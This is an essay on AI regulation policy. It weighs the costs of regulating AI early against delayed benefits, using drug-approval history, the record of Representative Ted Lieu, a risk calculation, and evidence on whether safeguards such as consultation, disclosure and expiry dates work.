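80,000 Hours lists suppressing extremely beneficial technology among the ways its readers could do harm. Some people who expect AI to transform the world still think that most regulation should wait. One of them is Dean Ball, the main drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan, who appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast in an episode about why AI is "a huge deal" but "we shouldn't regulate it yet".

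Acting early is difficult because nobody knows exactly what to forbid. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu was "freaked out" by frontier AI and wanted regulation. A year later he told POLITICO that being scared was not enough, and that Congress would need to know what harm it was trying to stop. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a lobbying campaign at the time by IBM, Meta, Nvidia and others, which may have influenced Lieu, but his point was fair regardless.

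Early rules may also protect the largest companies from competition. A $5 million licence would be a minor expense for Google but could bankrupt a start-up.

The clearest example of lost benefits comes from medicine. Thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, mostly outside the US, and in 1962 Congress responded by making companies prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs then fell by more than half, and estimated that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Other economists dispute how much of the fall the law caused. People rarely notice when a patient dies because a drug arrived years late, so regulators hear much more about the harm they allow than about the benefits they delay.

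Supporters of early rules can reply that an AI catastrophe would be far worse than a bad drug. Suppose AI would prevent 5 million deaths a year, and a rule delays that benefit by one year. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the rule prevents more deaths than it causes as long as it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.06 percentage points. But this assumes that the rule lowers the risk. Someone who thinks the rule won't address the threat, or will help a more reckless developer, can accept the arithmetic and still oppose it.

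Both sides can cite Lieu's record. The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 was a specific harm, and Lieu had a bill two days after it became public. More than four months later the bill is still in committee, so waiting for evidence can leave people unprotected long after the evidence arrives. But the bill's text also had gaps that a slower process might have caught.

The case for waiting is much weaker for rules that mainly produce information. Requiring companies to report serious incidents would delay few benefits and would help officials decide whether they need stricter rules.

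### Do the safeguards work?

80,000 Hours generally advises people to get training, learn from others in the field and take on only the projects they have the ability and influence to handle. Ideally, they should also rule out actions that might have a big negative effect. Its 2019 article adds that people should be honest, avoid scheming and take great care with confidential information. This advice is sensible, but there seems to be no evidence that people who follow it do less harm than people who don't.

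Taken literally, the first rule would forbid most important work, since export controls, licensing and emergency powers could all have large negative effects. A more practical rule is to avoid actions that are both risky and hard to undo.

The case for consulting other people is stronger. Suppose ten staffers each consider leaking a company's confidential test results, and leaking would do harm. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it would help, and they all decide alone, the chance that at least one leaks is 65%. Talking to each other first would prevent many of these mistakes. It helps less if all ten have the same friends, funders and assumptions, so it is better to include at least one person who is likely to disagree.

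Disclosure is the most common remedy proposed for conflicts of interest, but it can fail. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guesses were high. When those advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A fellowship that names its donors is still better than one that hides them. Keeping fellows off their funders' main issues, as Stretton suggests, would address the conflict more directly, but it would also stop many AI fellows from working on AI safety.

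Outside review has worked at least once in AI policy, when critics found serious flaws in Anthropic's draft bill within three days of the leak. Expiry dates have a longer record. The PATRIOT Act's phone records power had one, which gave Congress regular chances to reconsider it. Congress renewed the power several times and ended the mass collection of phone records only in June 2015, nearly 14 years after passing the act and two years after Snowden revealed how the power was being used.
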